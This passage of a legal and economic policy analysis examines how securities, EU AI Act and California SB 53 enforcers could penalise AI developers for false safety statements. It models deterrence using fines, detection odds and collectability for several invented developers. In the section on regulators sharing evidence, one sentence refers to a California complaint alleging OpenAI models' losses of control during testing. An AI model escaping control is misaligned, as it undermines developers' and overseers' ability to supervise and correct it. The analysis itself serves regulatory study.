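False safety claims can also harm investors, which gives securities regulators a reason to act. In January 2019 a mining-waste dam owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Vale in April 2022, alleging that the company had manipulated dam safety audits since 2016, obtained fraudulent stability certificates, and misled local governments, communities and investors.

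Vale's shares traded in New York as depositary receipts, so American securities law applied even though the dam, the audits and the company's headquarters were in Brazil. According to the SEC, Vale had assured investors in its sustainability reports that it followed strict international practices and that all its dams had been certified as stable. Vale's market value fell by more than $4 billion after the dam collapsed. In March 2023, Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million, consisting of a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in profits and interest.

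That money was for misleading investors. Vale's settlement with Brazilian authorities over the damage was worth about $7 billion. The SEC could use the false certificates as evidence that Vale's statements to investors were untrue, without having to enforce Brazilian mining law or show that Vale owed Brazil a fine for the certificates.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the Chinese developer Alibaba, whose shares also trade in New York, could face the same kind of case over claims that their models were safe. American securities fraud law also covers private companies when they sell shares to investors, though they publish fewer statements that a regulator could check.

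To act against a developer for lying in a confidential reply to the AI Office, the SEC would need a related statement to investors, such as a claim that the company complies with EU law. Investors would never have seen the reply itself. A warning about future risks can also mislead them. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million for telling investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that someone had. A developer would take a similar risk if it told investors it "could" face an EU investigation while knowing it had already sent the AI Office false results.

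A serious limitation of investor law for AI safety is that it protects investors rather than the public. A false test result can lead to liability only if it would matter to a reasonable investor, and a danger that never affects the company's business may not. The Vale case also came after a disaster had made the truth hard to hide.

China has also punished a lie told largely to foreigners. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq in New York, invented about 2 billion yuan of sales in 2019. The SEC obtained a $180 million settlement, and China's market regulator fined Luckin and companies that had helped it a total of 61 million yuan for misleading the public. The regulator acted under China's own unfair competition law, so it didn't need to enforce an American rule.

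### What regulators may share

Much of the evidence a second enforcer needs may be in another regulator's files. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they obtain. They may share this information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only if the two sides have an arrangement that keeps it adequately confidential and the exchange complies with relevant international and trade agreements.

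The Commission has no publicly known arrangement of this kind with California's attorney general. Before making one, it might have to decide whether a state official counts as one of the "regulatory authorities of third countries" that Article 78 mentions. But state agencies can work with foreign regulators. California's privacy agency signed a cooperation declaration with its French counterpart, CNIL, in 2024, mainly to share research and good practice.

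Information could be just as hard to send in the other direction. SB 53 allows California's officials to pass on reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign regulators. A developer can consent to sharing, as merging companies often do so that competition authorities can exchange information, but one that has given two regulators different numbers would have a strong reason to refuse.

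More than 120 securities regulators have signed an agreement, first drawn up in 2002, under which they obtain documents and testimony for one another, but AI regulators have no comparable arrangement.

American federal courts can help the Commission gather evidence, even though they won't collect its fines. Under section 1782 of Title 28, a judge may order someone in the United States to provide documents or testimony for a foreign proceeding. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a Commission competition case qualified, because the Commission makes a decision that courts can then review. The same reasoning should apply to a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act. The Commission could ask a judge in San Francisco to order a former employee or a testing firm to hand over the original test results.

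The judge could still refuse, and the Commission may not want to ask. In *Intel*, the Commission told the Supreme Court that it did not want this kind of help, because complainants could use American courts to get around its own rules on access to evidence. The HOMEFRONT Act would also stop American authorities from cooperating with investigations under foreign censorship laws, so a developer could try to use the Act to block a request.

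The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against deceptive business practices, can share evidence with foreign authorities and investigate for them in some cases. A false safety claim to consumers might qualify. But in August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned American technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring Americans to satisfy European laws could be illegal. The FTC may therefore be slow to help the AI Office, even in a case about lying.

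Using public documents avoids most of these problems. The AI Office can read what California alleges in its complaint about OpenAI's losses of control during testing. It could then ask OpenAI about the same events in a request under Article 91 and compare the answer with the complaint, without permission from California or Washington.

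## What a false statement would cost three kinds of developer

A developer that is thinking of lying can compare what the lie would gain it with what the lie would probably cost. In a simple model, the penalties deter the lie if

G < d × (s × c × F + L)

- G is the gain from the lie, such as the sales a developer keeps by avoiding a delay.
- d is the chance that the regulator detects the lie.
- s is the chance that the fine survives an appeal.
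- c is the collectible share of the fine.
- F is the fine.
- L is what the developer loses in market access and reputation once the lie is known.

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. The letter c reflects a problem that Shavell (1986) described in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 of liability has no deterrent effect. The same is true of a foreign developer that may be rich but keeps its money abroad, where the regulator cannot reach it.

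Nobody has measured d, s or L for AI developers. The values below are illustrative, and only the legal maximums come from the statutes.

### The maximum fine for each developer

The first of three invented developers is American. Its turnover is €4 billion, including €800 million from the EU, and its Irish subsidiary owes it large licence fees. The second is Chinese and publishes models that anyone can download. Its turnover is €200 million, including €8 million from European customers who pay to use its models online, and it owns nothing in the EU. The third is a new company in San Francisco that has raised €2 billion from investors but has a turnover of only €2 million. It keeps €3 million in a Dublin bank account.

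The table also includes OpenAI, which had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*. Anthropic's was nearly $4.6 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *We must pay Google the difference*, so its maximum penalties would be about the same as the invented American developer's. The conversions assume a euro is worth $1.15.

| Developer | Turnover in the preceding year | Article 101 (models) | Article 99(5) (AI systems) | SB 53, per violation |
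|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €11.4 billion | €341 million | €114 million | $1 million |
| Large American developer | €4 billion | €120 million | €40 million | $1 million |
| Chinese developer | €200 million | €15 million | €7.5 million | None |
| New company | €2 million | €15 million | €20,000 | None |

The percentage cap exceeds the fixed cap once turnover passes €500 million under Article 101 and €750 million under Article 99(5). A developer with a turnover of €600 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €18 million (3% of turnover) for a false statement about a model, but the fixed €7.5 million for one about an AI system.

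Below those points, the fixed sum is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The Article 101 maximum is 7.5% of the Chinese developer's turnover and 750% of the new company's. Article 99(5) avoids this for small firms by capping their fines at the lower figure. The new company should qualify despite its €2 billion, because a firm with few employees needs only a low turnover or a small balance sheet. It could lose this status if a large corporation owned a quarter or more of it. The Chinese developer is assumed to be too big for the lower cap.

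SB 53 penalises only large frontier developers, so neither of the two smaller companies would owe California anything unless its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million. For a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue, a $1 million penalty is less than two hours' sales.

### Which year's turnover counts

News reports often give a young company's "annualised" revenue, which is usually its latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI's was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*. Three percent of that is $642 million, but the law uses turnover for a whole financial year, and 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue is $392 million.

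Article 101 refers to "the preceding financial year" without saying what the year must precede. In competition cases, it is normally the year before the Commission's decision, not the year before the infringement. If the same applies here, the date of the decision could greatly change the maximum fine for a fast-growing developer. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company reportedly told investors that it had another $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter. A fine imposed in December 2026 could be at most about $138 million, while one imposed in January 2027 for the same false answer could be almost $1 billion.

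The Commission therefore loses little by investigating a growing company slowly. A developer whose sales were collapsing would benefit from delay, but the maximum fine would never fall below €15 million.

### What the lie would cost

The starting assumptions for all three developers are a 25% chance of detection, an 80% chance that the fine survives an appeal, and a fine at the Article 101 maximum. If the lie is discovered, the American developer loses €200 million and the Chinese developer loses €2 million, each equal to three months of EU sales. The new company has few sales to lose, but its investors demand better terms in the next funding round, which costs it €40 million.

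For the American developer, whose fine the Commission could collect in full, the expected cost is 25% × (80% × 100% × €120 million + €200 million), or €74 million. The penalties deter it from any lie that would gain it less than that. The table shows each developer's expected cost and how it varies when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Large American developer | Chinese developer | New company |
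|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | €74 million | €0.5 million | €10.6 million |
| Chance of detection doubles to 50% | €148 million | €1 million | €21.2 million |
| None of the fine is collectible | €50 million | €0.5 million | €10 million |
| All of the fine is collectible | €74 million | €3.5 million | €13 million |
| The fine is a tenth of the maximum | €52.4 million | €0.5 million | €10.3 million |

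The last row is probably more realistic than the first, because past fines for false answers have mostly been far below the maximum.

For the American developer, detection matters much more than collection. Doubling the chance of detection adds €74 million to the expected cost of a false statement, while making the fine wholly uncollectible removes only €24 million. Detection exposes the company to lost business as well as the fine, whereas collection affects only the fine.

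Even so, €74 million may not be enough to deter lying. Suppose an honest test report would delay by one month a model that the developer expects to earn €1 billion a year. The developer would lose about €83 million in sales, so lying would be more profitable, at least if those sales cost little to supply. The chance of detection would have to be above 28% to make lying unprofitable. If the developer lost no business when the lie came out, the chance would need to be about 87%, because the fine would be the only deterrent.

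For the **Chinese developer**, collection matters more than detection. If detection were certain, the expected cost would rise only to €2 million, because the fine would still go unpaid. If the fine were fully collectible but detection did not improve, the expected cost would rise to €3.5 million. Doing both would raise it to €14 million.

Suppose the developer understates how much computation it used in training, and so avoids €1 million of work on the duties for models with systemic risk. Under the starting values, it would expect to gain more from the lie than it would lose. Doubling the chance of detection would only make the expected loss equal to the gain, but a collectible fine would clearly deter the developer.

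This developer might well be more likely to be caught than the American one, at least if it lies about what its model can do, because anyone can download the model and test it. Testing doesn't help much with a lie about training, which leaves less evidence in the published weights. And a developer with so little to lose in Europe may not bother to lie, since ignoring the Commission's questions would cost it no more.

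**The new company.** Whether detection or collection matters more depends on the company's investors. If exposure would cost it €40 million in the next funding round, detection matters more, as it does for the American developer. If the investors don't care, the expected cost of a false statement drops to €0.6 million. Doubling the chance of detection would raise that to €1.2 million, while making the whole fine collectible would raise it to €3 million.

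I would be cautious about assuming that investors always punish a lie.

They lose money if a ban delays the company's first product, but they gain if the lie gets the product to market before a competitor's.

If the company were based in Paris, the Commission could collect the full €15 million, which is seven and a half years of its sales but less than 1% of the money it has raised. Under Article 99(5), collection would hardly matter, because the maximum fine is €20,000. With the same chances of detection and of the fine surviving an appeal, the expected cost is €4,000.

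### Why a higher maximum would not help everywhere

Lawmakers can raise a maximum fine at almost no cost, whereas detecting more lies requires testers, investigators and time. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves deterrence unchanged and saves money on enforcement. The model above makes the same assumption about developers. But founders who enjoy a gamble would respond more to the chance of detection, and cautious managers more to the size of the fine.

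Raising the maximum fines doesn't help when the regulator can't collect the money. If the EU raised all its maximums tenfold, the American developer's expected cost would rise from €74 million to €290 million, provided the Commission could still collect everything. The Chinese developer's would stay at €0.5 million. The new company's would stay at €10.6 million, because the Commission could still take only the €3 million in Dublin.

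A fine that only takes back the gain is also too small. If the regulator detects one lie in four, the fine must exceed four times the gain to deter on its own, or five times if courts overturn one fine in five on appeal. Article 99, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows national authorities to consider the financial benefit a company gained or the loss it avoided. Article 101 does not list this factor, but the Commission could probably consider it as part of the infringement's gravity.

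Regulators can raise the chance of detection by extending the time limit for imposing a fine. If the Commission has a 10% chance each year of discovering a lie, it has a 41% chance of discovering it within the usual five-year limit. If its investigative steps extend the limit to the maximum of ten years, the chance rises to 65%. But a developer may care less about a fine that far in the future.

### Careless mistakes

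The penalties may work better against carelessness than against deliberate lies. Shavell argues that limited assets weaken deterrence less under a negligence rule, where a party that takes proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Article 101 resembles a negligence rule because the Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

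Suppose a developer has €4 million in the EU and could be fined €15 million. Checking a reply properly costs €50,000, and an unchecked reply has a 10% chance of containing a serious error. With the same chances of detection and of the fine surviving an appeal, skipping the check has an expected cost of 10% × 25% × 80% × €4 million, or €80,000. Checking removes the developer's liability, so it should pay for the check. If it were liable even for errors it could not have avoided, and the check only halved the chance of an error, checking would save it only €40,000, less than the check costs.

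*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) disputes the view that a negligence rule generally eases the problem. It also separates defendants who never come to court from those who come but cannot pay, which is roughly the distinction between d and c in the model.

### Requiring money in advance

Shavell (2005) examines minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance as remedies when defendants have too few assets to pay. The EU could adapt the first by requiring every non-EU provider to deposit €15 million before putting a model on the market. On the starting values, this would raise the Chinese developer's expected cost to €3.5 million and the new company's to €13 million, without any help from a foreign court.

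The new company could easily afford the deposit. It would equal almost two years of the Chinese developer's European sales, so that developer might stop selling in the EU and leave Europeans to download its models from elsewhere. A small, honest developer might not have the money.

Insurance would cost a developer less than funding a deposit, but it is poorly suited to penalties for false statements. Many countries restrict insurance against regulatory fines, and Shavell found that insurance can weaken the incentive to take care when the insurer cannot observe what its customer does. An insurer would have at least as much trouble as the Commission in telling whether a developer's test results were true.
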